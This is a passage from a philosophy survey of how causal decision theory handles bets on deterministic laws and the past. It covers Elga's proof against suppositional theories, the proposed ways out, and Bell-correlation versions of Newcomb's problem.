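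Williamson and Sandgren's first solution uses impossible worlds, which are complete situations that could not occur. Daniel Nolan had already used them to make sense of counterfactuals like these. Suppose the past and L determine that you bet for L. In the closest situation where you bet against L, the past and L are unchanged, even though they determine that you bet for it. To stop the contradiction from spreading, Williamson and Sandgren count a situation as less similar to ours the more impossibilities it contains. L then has the same truth value whichever bet you make, so CDT recommends betting for L whenever your credence in it is above one half. CDT also recommends endorsing H.

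Schwarz had suggested something similar in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), but Williamson and Sandgren report that he was uneasy about how to assign values to contradictory outcomes. They answer that the value depends on which outcome holds in the impossible situation. This seems enough for simple bets, where the contradiction concerns how you came to act and not whether you win.

Their second solution reinterprets the bet. When scientists argue about the laws, they want to know which laws govern this world, not which would govern a world where they had acted differently. So we can take L to mean "the actual world obeys L", where "the actual world" always refers to this one (philosophers call such an expression a rigid designator). If this world obeys L, that remains true even when you consider a situation where L fails. CDT then recommends betting on L, without any need for impossible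 worlds.

A critic could insist that the bet is about whatever world would result from the choice. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this is not a coherent decision problem, because the choice would change which bet would win. They therefore accept that CDT gives no recommendation in this case. A recommendation would be more satisfying, though it is hard to think of a reason to want such a bet.

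Neither solution helps Suzie. Both hold P fixed, so CDT still prefers Bet 1 by $9. Williamson and Sandgren give a simpler example of the same failure. A bet costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays you $100 if you actually do not, and declining it leaves you with nothing. If b is your credence that you will take the bet, CDT values taking it at:

−10b + 100(1 − b) = 100 − 110b

This is positive whenever b is below about 0.91, so under CDT most people should take a bet that nobody can win. Williamson and Sandgren accept that these cases refute standard CDT and respond by also changing its decision rule.

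### Giving up closure

Gallow also wants to keep the laws and the past fixed, and he does so by rejecting closure. In his view, a counterfactual is causal because it holds fixed whatever the supposed event does not influence, so you have to know what influences what before you can evaluate it. Your choice influences neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe, so both would have been the same if you had chosen differently. But Gallow denies that everything they jointly entail would also have been the same.

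He tests the theory on a pair of bets adapted from Ahmed's. In the first, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle will ever occur. Bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. On Lewis's account, if you take A you will win $10, but you would have won $11 with B. If you take B you will win $1, but you would have won nothing with A. B seems a dollar better either way, although you are certain that A pays $10 and B pays $1. The second case has the same payoffs, but the bets are on whether the universe began in a particular state, and you know that it did. Dorr's account leads to the same mistake there. If both the laws and the initial conditions stay fixed, CDT recommends A in both cases.

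However, these bets differ from Suzie's because she does not know whether P is true and would learn this from her choice. CDT recommended Bet 1 to her because it held the past fixed. Gallow's theory will make the same bad recommendation unless it lets P vary while holding fixed the state that makes P true or false.

Rejecting closure also causes a problem outside decision theory, because people routinely combine several things that would have been true and work out what follows. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz explains how the theory is supposed to keep both the laws and the past, but says he is not convinced. He had already asked in his 2014 post how to calculate an option's value if its counterfactual consequences cannot be combined. If it is true that you would win and also true that some condition for losing would hold, a theory of choice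 needs a rule for which of the two to count.

### Letting the context decide

McNamara thinks the mistake is to use one rule for every counterfactual. He borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of whether Caesar would have used nuclear weapons or catapults if he had fought in Korea. Either answer can be right, depending on whether we are thinking about modern weapons or Caesar's own. McNamara proposes that each context raises a question, and that we hold its answer fixed when we suppose something different. In a decision, the question must be about things our choice does not cause. Each possible answer must also be compatible with every option and, together with the option we take, must settle what we get.

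In the bet on the laws, if we hold fixed whether L is true, the bet for L is worth close to $1 and the bet against it close to nothing. In Newcomb's problem, if we hold fixed how much money is in the opaque box, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box.

Suzie's case is harder. In McNamara's version, H describes a particular ancient state of the world. She is almost certain of a law L that leads from H to Bet 2, and from any other state to Bet 1. The bets are now on H, with the same payoffs as before. She could ask whether H is true, and Bet 1 would then dominate. But she could also divide the possibilities like this:

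| | L is true | L is false, H is true | L is false, H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Lose $1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Bet 1 no longer dominates, and since Suzie is almost certain of L, Bet 2 is better. She cannot hold both H and L fixed, because together they rule out one of her options. McNamara thinks neither question should take priority. When the answers to two questions conflict in this way, he holds fixed only what they have in common, which here is nothing. He shows that Suzie's credence in "if I took this bet, I would win" then equals her credence that she wins given that she takes it. CDT and EDT therefore agree, valuing Bet 2 at about $1 and Bet 1 at about −$1.

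The proposal handles both of Ahmed's bets and still recommends two boxes in the standard Newcomb problem. Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* argues that causal theorists cannot keep everything they want. Elga thinks the dominance argument is just as good for Suzie's Bet 1 as for two-boxing. McNamara replies that Newcomb's problem raises only one question. He rules out the question of whether the predictor is right, because your choice can affect the answer.

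This reply seems to fail in one version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if your brain was in state H yesterday, and you are almost certain of a law L under which H leads to one-boxing and any other state leads to two-boxing. Your choice does not cause L to be true. If L is true, one-boxing gets you $1,000,000 and two-boxing gets you $1,000. If L is false, you can divide the possibilities further by whether the box is full. This gives you a second question that meets all of McNamara's conditions, just as in Suzie's case. If the two questions compete, his theory recommends one-boxing. He could reply that someone choosing between the boxes is not normally thinking about L. But then two people with the same beliefs could face the same boxes and get different advice because only one of them was thinking about L.

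## Elga's proof and the ways out of it

Each repair to causal decision theory (CDT) described so far changes what an agent holds fixed when supposing a different choice, and most still fail in some bet on the past or the laws. Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* shows why, by proving that no single way of supposing a choice can deliver the verdicts causal theorists want in two simple cases.

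### Suppositional decision theories

A suppositional decision theory values an act by the expected value of its outcome, using the credences you get by supposing that you perform it. Let P be your present credences and P_A your credences on the supposition that you do A. Then:

U(A) = sum over all w of P_A(w) × v(w)

Here w ranges over possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and v(w) is how much you value w. Elga requires only that P_A obey the ordinary rules of probability and give A a probability of 1.

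Evidential decision theory (EDT) and the main versions of CDT all fit this formula. They differ in how they get from P to P_A. For any state S, such as the opaque box being full:

EDT: P_A(S) = P(S | A)

Gibbard and Harper's CDT: P_A(S) = P(if I were to do A, S would obtain)

Lewis's CDT: P_A(S) = sum over all K of P(K) × P(S | A and K)

If you replaced Gibbard and Harper's counterfactual with another conditional, or defined Lewis's dependency hypotheses differently, you would normally still have a suppositional theory. Ahmed had argued against versions of CDT one at a time, which Elga compares to whack-a-mole, because a causal theorist could always hope that a new version would escape the arguments. Elga's proof applies to all suppositional theories, including any that nobody has proposed yet.

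### The two cases

Let D be the proposition that some particular deterministic regularities, such as those of a version of Newtonian mechanics, are laws of nature without exceptions. Your credence in D is above one half, and you are certain that nothing you do now affects the laws or the distant past.

In "Betting on the laws", you raise your hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D. You care only about being right, which is worth 1, while being wrong is worth 0. Elga thinks it is obvious that you should raise your hand.

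In "Newcomb on the past", your options and credences are the same, but you no longer care whether D is true. You care about H, the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. In dollars, the payoffs might be:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| You raise your hand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You keep it down | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

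The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with H being true in place of the million being in the box. You cannot affect what the world was like in 1900, and keeping your hand down pays $1,000 more whether or not H is true. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same kind of reason seems committed to keeping their hand down.

### The proof

If D is true, your act reveals whether H is true. Suppose D is true and you raise your hand. The state of the world in 1900 then led to this by the laws in D, so H is true. If D is true and you keep your hand down, H is false. Two combinations are therefore impossible and get probability 0. Elga uses six letters for the other probabilities:

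| | H and D | H, not D | Neither | D, not H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | c | 0 |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | f | e |

Each row adds up to 1. In Betting on the laws, raising your hand wins if D is true, which has probability a. Keeping it down wins if D is false, which has probability d + f. For the theory to recommend raising your hand, we need:

d + f < a

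In Newcomb on the past, write M for the large prize and T for the small one. Raising your hand is worth M(a + b). Keeping it down is worth Md + T(d + e + f), which is just Md + T. For the theory to recommend keeping it down, we need M(a + b) < Md + T, or:

a + b − d < T/M

The dominance argument works however small T is compared with M. So this has to hold even when T/M is as close to zero as you like, which means that a + b − d cannot be positive:

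a ≤ d − b

Together, the two requirements imply that d + f < d − b, and so f + b < 0. But f and b are probabilities, so their sum cannot be negative, and therefore no suppositional theory can give both verdicts.

An example shows how existing theories fail. Suppose your credence in D is 0.9, you think you are equally likely to raise your hand or keep it down whether or not D is true, and if D is false then H is as likely as not, whatever you do. Lewis's miracles and Dorr's fixed laws then give these values:

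| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past fixed, laws may vary (Lewis) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Laws fixed, past may vary (Dorr) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

If we hold the past fixed, keeping your hand down is better by $1,000 in Newcomb on the past, as a two-boxer would want, but in Betting on the laws, endorsing D is worth 0.45 and denying it 0.55. If we hold the laws fixed instead, endorsing D is worth 0.9 and denying it 0.1, but in Newcomb on the past, raising your hand is worth $950,000 and keeping it down $51,000. EDT gives the same figures as Dorr's account here.

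Elga's second result does not mention payoffs at all. Causal theorists usually say that when you compare acts, you should keep your credences about anything you cannot influence. Supposing an act should then change neither your credence in H nor your credence in D:

a + b = P(H) = d

a = P(D) = e

Substituting a + b for d and a for e in d + e + f = 1 gives 2a + b + f = 1. So a, your credence in D, is at most one half. Anyone who thinks D more likely than not must therefore let H or D vary. A credence of 0.51 in one deterministic theory is enough to raise this problem.

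Elga declines to choose between the ways out. The main ones are:

| Response | Verdict given up | Betting on the laws | Newcomb on the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laws depend on your choice | Endorsing D | Deny D | Keep hand down |
| The past depends on your choice | Two-boxing | Endorse D | Raise hand |
| These are not real decisions | Either or both | No advice, or advice that assumes D is false | The same |
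| Ignore outcomes the laws exclude | Two-boxing, if you are sure of D | Endorse D, with a further repair | Raise hand if sure of D |
| Assume that each act is possible | Two-boxing, and sometimes endorsing D | Usually endorse D | Usually raise hand |
| Let the prizes change your credences | Neither | Endorse D | Keep hand down |
| Use a theory outside the class | Neither | Endorse D | Keep hand down |

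### Letting the laws or the past depend on the choice

Elga reports that the philosopher Adam Bales has some sympathy for the idea that, under determinism, your choice does influence the laws. The idea is most plausible on a Humean view, which says that laws are just a good summary of everything that happens. Raising your hand is one of those events, so it helps determine the summary. Someone who accepts this would say that Elga's first case is impossible as described, because nobody could rightly be certain of having no influence on D. But most people would find it strange to think they could refute Newtonian mechanics by keeping a hand down.

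Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, keeps the ordinary view that you cause neither the laws nor the past, but argues that you should evaluate an act by what would probably happen if you performed it, rather than by what it would cause. Under determinism, if you had acted differently, either the laws or the past would have been different.

Even without determinism, an act can cause an outcome that would have occurred without it. Kment gives an example in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. You and Mary each have a button. The first press of either button will make the world better tomorrow, and any later press does nothing. Your button disappears at 8 p.m., and you are certain that Mary will press hers soon afterwards. If you press yours, you will cause the improvement, but the world would have improved anyway. If you care only about the improvement and not about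 who causes it, you have no reason to press. Pressing is better on a theory that counts only what your act causes, but the options are equally good on a counterfactual theory.

In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow disputes Hedden's way of dividing the theories, pointing out that the earliest versions of CDT used counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation. Whether it is called counterfactual or causal, the theory needs an account of whether the laws or the past would have been different if you had acted differently. If it uses Lewis's miracles, it recommends denying D in the example above. The advantage of denying D is 0.1 however likely you think you are to raise your hand, so making up your mind first doesn't change the bad advice.

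The alternative is to let the past vary and raise your hand in Newcomb on the past. Followers of EDT readily do this. A causal theorist who agrees with Dorr can do it too and still take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Elga suggests that such a theorist might defend giving up the verdict that you shouldn't raise your hand by pointing out that nobody actually cares about anything like H, so our intuitions about what someone who did care should do may not deserve much weight.

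Kment replies with a bet that causes trouble for CDT even if the laws stay fixed. It has the same payoffs as Suzie's bets on the past, but the proposition is now that yesterday's actual state of the world, together with whatever the laws are, determines that she takes Bet 2. Because the proposition refers to yesterday's actual state, supposing a different past does not change its truth value. If the laws are also held fixed, it has the same truth value whichever bet she takes. CDT then prefers Bet 1 by $9, although Suzie is certain to lose $1 on it. The case is artificial, but so is the original, and Dorr's answer to the original does not apply here.

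### Denying that there is a decision to make

Some causal theorists say that CDT gives no bad advice in these cases because the agent has no decision to make. Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1988 that an agent who faces an infallible predictor cannot consistently think that both actions are open. Sandgren and Williamson object in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) that, if determinism is true, Sobel's reasoning would mean that nobody ever makes a decision, because the past and the laws always settle what you do. People who think free choice is compatible with determinism already reject this reasoning.

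James Joyce gave a more careful version in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. His argument depends on how you describe the states. When you decide whether to take an umbrella, you can use the states "rain" and "no rain", and neither settles what you do. In Ahmed's bet on the past, your winnings depend on a claim that, together with the laws, settles what you do, so the states have to include your act. Joyce says that someone deliberating about such a problem is engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one", meaning that they are trying to work out what they will do.

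Sandgren and Williamson see no reason why caring about the truth of a deterministic claim should take away your choice. You still do not know what you are determined to do, and you can still deliberate. There is also useful advice to give. In one example, Barbara is almost sure that the past and the laws determine her to take a bet and lose $100, while Ian is almost sure that they determine him to take the same bet and win $200. Surely Barbara should decline the bet and Ian should accept it.

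They also describe a case in which each state rules out only one of three options:

| | P, which rules out A1 | Q, which rules out A2 | R, which rules out A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| A2 | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| A3 | $10 | $10 | $0 |

Two options remain open in every state, so even Joyce should accept that this is a decision. If you are confident enough of P, the usual calculation recommends A1 because of the $100. But you can win the $100 only by doing something that P rules out, so A1 is certain to pay nothing. A2 or A3 would be better. Joyce's view provides no method for reaching that answer.

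As Kment reads it, Joyce's review advises choosing as if D were false, because if D is true you have no real choice. In Newcomb on the past, this supports keeping your hand down. In Betting on the laws, it seems to support denying D, however confident you are that D is true. Kment illustrates the problem with a bet on determinism itself. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. Someone who followed this rule would bet against determinism even if they were nearly certain it was true, risking $1,000,000 to win $1.

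Toby Solomon's *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2021) traces the difficulty to impossible combinations of act and state, such as keeping your hand down when H and D rule it out. Such a combination has no outcome, so we cannot give it a sensible value. But the reasoning that supports two-boxing gives it a probability above zero, and multiplying this by an undefined value leaves the expected value of the act undefined. Solomon sees three ways to avoid this, each with a drawback. You could assume, whatever your evidence, that your choice is not predetermined. You could give up the argument for always taking two boxes. Or you could count outcomes that you know cannot happen, which leads to the mistakes in Ahmed's cases.

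### Ignoring outcomes that would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson think the mistake is to count such outcomes. Simone is certain of determinism and has credence 0.99 in a claim about the past. She can bet on the claim, winning a $10,000 car if it is true and losing $10 if it is false. But she knows that if it is true, the past and the laws determine that she will not bet. CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals values the bet at 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10, or about $9,900, even though the claim is false and she loses $10 if she bets.

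They accept that, if the claim is true, Simone would have won the car by betting. They deny that this gives her a reason to bet, because she could win only if the laws were different. Their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, has three steps. You first cross out each combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis that you know would break the laws. For each act, you then take your credences conditional on the hypotheses that remain. Finally, you calculate expected value in the usual causal way:

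U(A) = sum over remaining K of P(K | some remaining hypothesis is true) × u(K and A)

For Simone, this makes betting worth −$10 and declining worth nothing. It also gives the sensible answers in the table above, with A1 worth nothing and the other two acts worth $10 each. In an ordinary Newcomb problem there is usually nothing to cross out, so the theory still recommends taking both boxes.

The theory may look like a version of EDT, since in Simone's case it uses the probability of the claim given that she bets. Sandgren and Williamson reply that they rule out an outcome because the laws exclude it, not because the act is evidence against it. The distinction is clear enough in principle, though it doesn't change the numbers in cases like hers.

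In Newcomb on the past, the advice depends on how sure you are of D. If you are certain of it, you exclude the outcomes where you raise your hand and H is false, and those where you keep it down and H is true. Raising your hand is then worth $1,000,000 and keeping it down $1,000. If you are only 99% sure of D, the authors leave the matter open. They consider whether excluding an outcome requires certainty that it breaks the laws, high confidence, or knowledge. If it requires certainty, the slightest doubt about D restores the usual causal advice. If high confidence is enough, a tiny change in credence at the threshold reverses the advice, unless the threshold is vague.

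Crossing out outcomes does not by itself stop the laws from varying, so the selective theory needs a further change to handle betting on the laws. Williamson and Sandgren combine it with one of their other proposals, either impossible worlds or a reinterpretation of the bet. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, also questions whether the selective theory can recommend two boxes in every Newcomb problem, as Williamson and Sandgren had hoped.

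Kment objects that crossing out whole outcomes is too crude. Suppose you are certain of determinism, and a coin tossed yesterday had a 60% chance of landing tails. Let Q be the proposition that the past and the actual laws determine that you keep your hand down. You bet $1 on "Q or heads" by raising your hand, or $1 on "Q and tails" by keeping it down. If you raise your hand, Q is false, so you win only if the coin landed heads, which has a 40% chance. If you keep it down, Q is true, so you win if the coin landed tails, which has a 60% chance.

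But you could lawfully win or lose with either act, depending on the coin, so neither outcome is excluded. The selective theory then agrees with ordinary CDT. If p is your credence in Q, the expected value of raising your hand is 0.4 + 0.6p and that of keeping it down is 0.6p. Raising your hand therefore comes out 40 cents better, which is the wrong answer. A defender could distinguish winning because of the coin from winning because of Q, and exclude only the second. Sandgren and Williamson do not currently allow this, since they define outcomes by what the agent cares about.

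### Assuming that each act is possible

Kment proposes evaluating an act on the assumption that it is compatible with everything your decision does not affect, including the past and the laws. You first update your credences on that assumption and then reason causally. The rationale is that you should defer to a version of yourself who knows all these unaffected facts. If the facts rule out an act, that version of you cannot assign it a value, so you should consider only the situations in which the act is possible.

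This works out as a mixture of EDT and CDT. Let q be your credence, assuming that A is possible, that the unaffected facts determine whether you do A. Then:

U(A) = q × (EDT's value for A if they do) + (1 − q) × (CDT's value for A if they do not)

In the earlier example, your credence in D is 0.9. If we assume that nothing determines your choice when D is false, there is a 0.45 chance that D is true and you are determined to raise your hand, and a 0.1 chance that D is false. Raising your hand is possible only in those two cases, so q is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Endorsing D is therefore worth 0.82 and denying it 0.18. In Newcomb on the past, raising your hand is worth about $909,000 and keeping it down about $92,000. Kment gives up two-boxing in this case, and the same approach handles the bet with the coin.

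The theory sometimes recommends denying a law you believe. In one of Kment's examples, there is a 60% chance that L is true and you are determined to deny it, a 10% chance that L is true and you are determined to assert it, and a 30% chance that L is false and nothing determines what you do. Your credence in L is therefore 0.7. You can assert L only in the last two situations, which have a total probability of 40%, and L is true in a quarter of that. You can deny L only in the first and last, which have a total probability of 90%, and L is false in a third of that. Because a third is more than a quarter, the theory recommends denying L. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it means that the theory gives up both of Elga's verdicts in some cases.

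It also changes the advice in ordinary Newcomb problems. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and your credence that the box is full is one half. If you are certain that nothing determines your choice, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If you are certain that the past and the laws determine it, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. The change is sudden, because you should still take both boxes if you think the past gives your choice a chance of 0.9999 without determining it. Kment replies that the relevant credences also change suddenly, since a very unlikely act is still possible, while an act the facts exclude is not.

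That reply explains the jump, but it means a causal theorist can seldom recommend taking both boxes. Suppose you think you are equally likely to take one box or both, and that the figures above hold in each situation. One-boxing then has the higher value if your credence that your choice is determined exceeds about 0.2%. Most two-boxers are not 99.8% sure that their choice is undetermined, so they would have to become one-boxers.

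### Credences that change with the prizes

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's algebra but denies that causal theorists must give something up. Elga's proof uses the same credences in both cases. Fusco thinks that learning what prizes are on offer can change how likely you think you are to perform each act, and that this can change your credences about what the laws predict.

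Fusco treats the laws as a very good predictor. In an example with a human predictor, you live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. You begin 75% sure that you will stay. The predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw you staying, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw you going. Under CDT, your starting credences give staying an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75. As you lean towards staying, you become surer that the $10 is in Hoboken, so the expected value of staying rises further.

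Suppose instead that the predictor put $20 in your bank account if she foresaw you staying, and that $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. This is a Newcomb problem, and going is $5 better whatever she predicted. As you lean towards going, you become surer that the $20 is not in your account. You started from the same credences in both problems, but you finish with different ones and rationally make different choices. So a proof that no single set of credences justifies both choices doesn't rule out a single agent making both. The philosopher Brian Skyrms had developed this account of deliberation, in which you move step by step towards whatever looks better at the moment. Fusco would also allow you to go to Secaucus for the $15, since going looks best once you are nearly sure that you will go.

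Fusco applies the same idea to Elga's cases. In Betting on the laws, you become confident that you will raise your hand and that D predicted it. In Newcomb on the past, you become confident of the opposite.

The New Jersey cases do show that a causal theorist can start from the same credences and choose differently, but the solution seems not to carry over to Betting on the laws. Fusco keeps Elga's two zeros, and also keeps the rule that supposing an act leaves your credence in anything you cannot influence unchanged. If that rule applies to H, then in Elga's letters:

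a ≤ a + b = d ≤ d + f

Endorsing D is worth a and denying it is worth d + f, so denying D is at least as good whatever your credences are. Suppose you become certain that you will raise your hand, and your credence in D is still 0.9. Endorsing D is then worth 0.9. But if the past is held fixed, keeping your hand down would have required D to be false, so denying D is worth 1. To recommend endorsing D, Fusco would have to let H vary in this case while holding it fixed in Newcomb on the past.

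Elga suggests that a theory could do that by using different ways of supposing in different decisions, though it would not be suppositional in his sense. McNamara develops the idea but does not use it to save both verdicts, since his theory agrees with EDT about the bet on the past. Elga worries about decisions that combine the two cases. Suppose you win $2,000 if you raise your hand and D is true, or if you keep it down and D is false, and you also get the payoffs from Newcomb on the past. You should raise your hand if you hold the laws fixed, and keep it down if you hold the past fixed. A theory that switches between the two ways of supposing needs a rule for this case.

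Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory offers another way to avoid the proof. You compare an act in each state with a benchmark for that state, such as the average value of your options there, and weight the differences by your credences conditional on the act. In Newcomb on the past, keeping your hand down is $500 above average whether or not H is true, so it comes out best whatever the weights. In Betting on the laws, being right is worth half a unit more than average and being wrong half a unit less, so you should endorse D if you would still believe it after learning what you chose. The theory therefore gives both of Elga's verdicts. But the average depends on which options you have, so adding one that nobody would choose can reverse the ranking of the others, unless the theory has a principled way to leave it out.

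## Quantum correlations as a Newcomb problem

Elga's cases require an agent who cares about the exact state of the world in 1900. Experiments on pairs of particles offer bets that physicists could settle in a laboratory, and some philosophers have argued that CDT recommends the losing side. Unlike a predictor's record, the correlations in these experiments are very hard to explain by a common cause.

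### Two devices with three settings

A source sends one particle to device A and another to device B, far away. Each device has a switch with settings 1, 2 and 3, and shows "yes" or "no" when its particle arrives. If physicists prepare the pair in a suitable joint state, known as an entangled state, quantum theory predicts three things:

- Each device shows "yes" half the time, whatever its setting.
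- When the two settings are the same, the readings always match.
- When the settings differ, the readings match 25% of the time.

The natural explanation is that the particles leave the source with matching instructions, such as "yes at 1, yes at 2, no at 3". That would explain why the readings always match at the same setting. But consider what each possible set of instructions implies when the settings differ:

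| Instructions for settings 1, 2, 3 | Settings 1 and 2 | Settings 1 and 3 | Settings 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | Match | Match | Match |
| 3 is the odd one out | Match | Differ | Differ |
| 2 is the odd one out | Differ | Match | Differ |
| 1 is the odd one out | Differ | Differ | Match |

In every row, the readings match for at least one of the three combinations. So if the experimenters choose among the combinations at random, the readings should match at least a third of the time. Quantum theory predicts that they match only a quarter of the time. Limits like the one-third minimum are called Bell inequalities, after physicist John Bell, who proved the first in 1964.

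Bell's theorem also covers theories in which the particles' hidden state fixes only the chance of each reading. It makes three assumptions:

- **Free choice of settings:** the hidden state is not correlated with the settings that the experimenters choose.
- **Parameter independence:** given the hidden state, the chance of a reading does not depend on the setting of the distant device.
- **Outcome independence:** given the hidden state and both settings, the chance of a reading does not depend on the distant reading.

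If the quantum predictions are right, at least one of these is false. But nobody can use the correlations to send a message, because each device shows "yes" half the time whatever happens at the other.

### A game with marbles

Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, uses a different Bell inequality to construct a game that resembles Newcomb's problem. Alice, in Amsterdam, has a long row of sealed boxes, each with a red button and a green button. Pressing a button releases a marble of that colour, marked +1 or −1, and destroys the box's other marble. Charlie has a matching row in Brisbane and presses buttons at random. For each pair of boxes, the host multiplies the two numbers. He averages these products for each combination of colours, and then calculates:

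F = (red, red) + (red, green) + (green, red) − (green, green)

Alice can leave with $1,000 or play for $1,000,000, which she wins if F is more than 2.8. Almost everyone who has played before has won.

Suppose the numbers are on the marbles before anyone presses a button. Let a and a′ be the numbers on Alice's red and green marbles in one box, and b and b′ the numbers on Charlie's. Then:

ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

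If Charlie's two numbers are equal, the second bracket is zero, and if they are opposite, the first bracket is zero. Either way, the total is 2 or −2. So if the choice of buttons has nothing to do with the numbers, F should be no more than about 2 over many boxes. But it is always close to 2√2, or about 2.828. The host explains that the boxes could predict which buttons people would press, and that the numbers on the marbles reflect this.

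Under EDT, Alice should play, because people who play nearly always win. If she follows CDT and believes the host, she holds the numbers fixed, expects F to be 2 at most, and takes the $1,000. Cavalcanti compares this to a choice among a million closed boxes, where a predictor has put $1,000,000 in the one it expects you to pick. You can also take an open box containing $1,000, but if the predictor expects you to do so, it puts the million in a closed box at random. Under CDT, the closed box you pick is worth $1, since it has one chance in a million of holding the money, so you should take the open box too.

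Unlike two-boxing, refusing to play is not causally dominant. With the numbers held fixed, some sequence of presses would usually win. CDT tells Alice to refuse only because she does not know which sequence that is and cannot expect to find it by luck.

Physicists could run this game with entangled particles, using two kinds of measurement in place of the two buttons. The advice of CDT then depends on what Alice thinks lies behind the correlations. Cavalcanti considers four possibilities:

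| Causal story | What explains the correlations | CDT's advice, according to Cavalcanti |
|---|---|---|
| Non-local causation | Events on one side influence the other side faster than light, as in Bohmian mechanics | Play |
| Backward causation | The choice of measurement influences the particles' earlier state | Play |
| Superdeterminism | A common cause influences both the choice of measurement and the hidden state | Refuse |
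| Acausal correlation | Nothing causes them | Refuse |

Superdeterminism has the same structure as the common-cause graph of Newcomb's problem, with the hidden state in place of the prediction. Few people find it credible, because it seems to need a conspiracy between the particles and whatever the experimenters use to choose. But all four explanations predict the same results, so Alice could not tell which is true however long she watched the game. The tickle defence does not help her either. Anyone who knew the hidden states could send signals faster than light, so Cavalcanti thinks they must stay hidden even in principle.

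Cavalcanti argues that CDT gives bad advice to anyone with even a slight credence in superdeterminism. If ε is Alice's credence in the stories that limit F to 2, her causal expectation of F is at most:

2ε + 2.828(1 − ε)

Alice's expected F under CDT is always below 2.828, so the host can set the winning score between the two. But the prize depends on whether F passes the winning score, not on its expected value. Suppose Alice assigns credence 0.05 to superdeterminism and 0.95 to non-local causation. Her expected F is then about 2.79, but CDT still gives her a 95% chance of winning, so playing is worth $950,000. The host would have to raise the price of playing, not the winning score, to make CDT recommend refusing.

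### Betting that the readings will match

Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, make this kind of change, using bets that one person can place on the two three-setting devices. (EPR stands for Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, who first drew attention to such correlations.) They find another mistake in Cavalcanti's argument. The calculation treats Charlie's choices of button as if they were Alice's own acts, but Alice does not control them, so she should treat them as evidence about the marbles.

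In their first kind of bet, both devices are at the same setting, and you pay z dollars to get $1 back if the readings match. Since they always match, EDT recommends the bet at any price below $1. CDT values the bet at x − z dollars, where x is your credence in the counterfactual "if I took this bet, the readings would match". Taking the bet does not cause the readings to match, so Ahmed and Caulton argue that x might be less than 1. If x is 0.9 and the price is 95 cents, CDT recommends refusing a bet that is certain to gain you 5 cents.

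A causal theorist can simply say that x should be 1. Ahmed therefore offers another bet in his 2014 book, which Schwarz, in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, describes. You first choose one of three combinations of settings: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. You then bet either that the readings will match, which pays $2 if you are right, or that they will differ, which pays $1. By the quantum statistics:

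V(match) = 0.25 × 2 = $0.50

V(differ) = 0.75 × 1 = $0.75

EDT recommends betting that they will differ. Now suppose you think that the particles carry instructions and that your choice does not affect them. Let p, q and r be your credences that the instructions produce a match for each combination of settings, from the largest to the smallest. Every possible set of instructions produces at least one match, so p + q + r is at least 1. Since q is no larger than p, it follows that:

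2p ≥ 1 − r

The left side is the value of the best bet on a match, and the right side is the value of the best bet on a difference. CDT therefore always permits some bet on a match, and requires one if you give any credence to the possibility that all three instructions are the same. But someone who keeps betting on a match will win 50 cents per bet on average, when they could have won 75.

Ahmed and Caulton sort explanations of the experiment into eight hypotheses, and argue that CDT fails on three of them. Each of these three involves a correlation without a causal connection. The correlation is between the hidden state and the settings on the first, between the two readings on the second, and between each reading and the distant setting on the third. They concede that the problem does not arise on the Many Worlds interpretation, on which every possible result occurs in some branch of reality.

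The argument about instructions applies directly only to the first hypothesis. To extend it to the others, Ahmed and Caulton say that a causal theorist must accept three conditions: your choice of bet makes no difference to the readings, the chance of each reading is independent of the other reading, and it is also independent of the distant setting. Let x and y now be the chances of "yes" on A and B when both are at setting 3. If the readings are independent but certain to match, then:

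xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1

Because x and y are probabilities, the only solutions are that both are 0 or both are 1. The same is true of the other settings. Each reading is therefore effectively fixed in advance, as if the particles carried instructions, and CDT again permits a bet on a match.

### Whether a causal theorist can use the quantum chances

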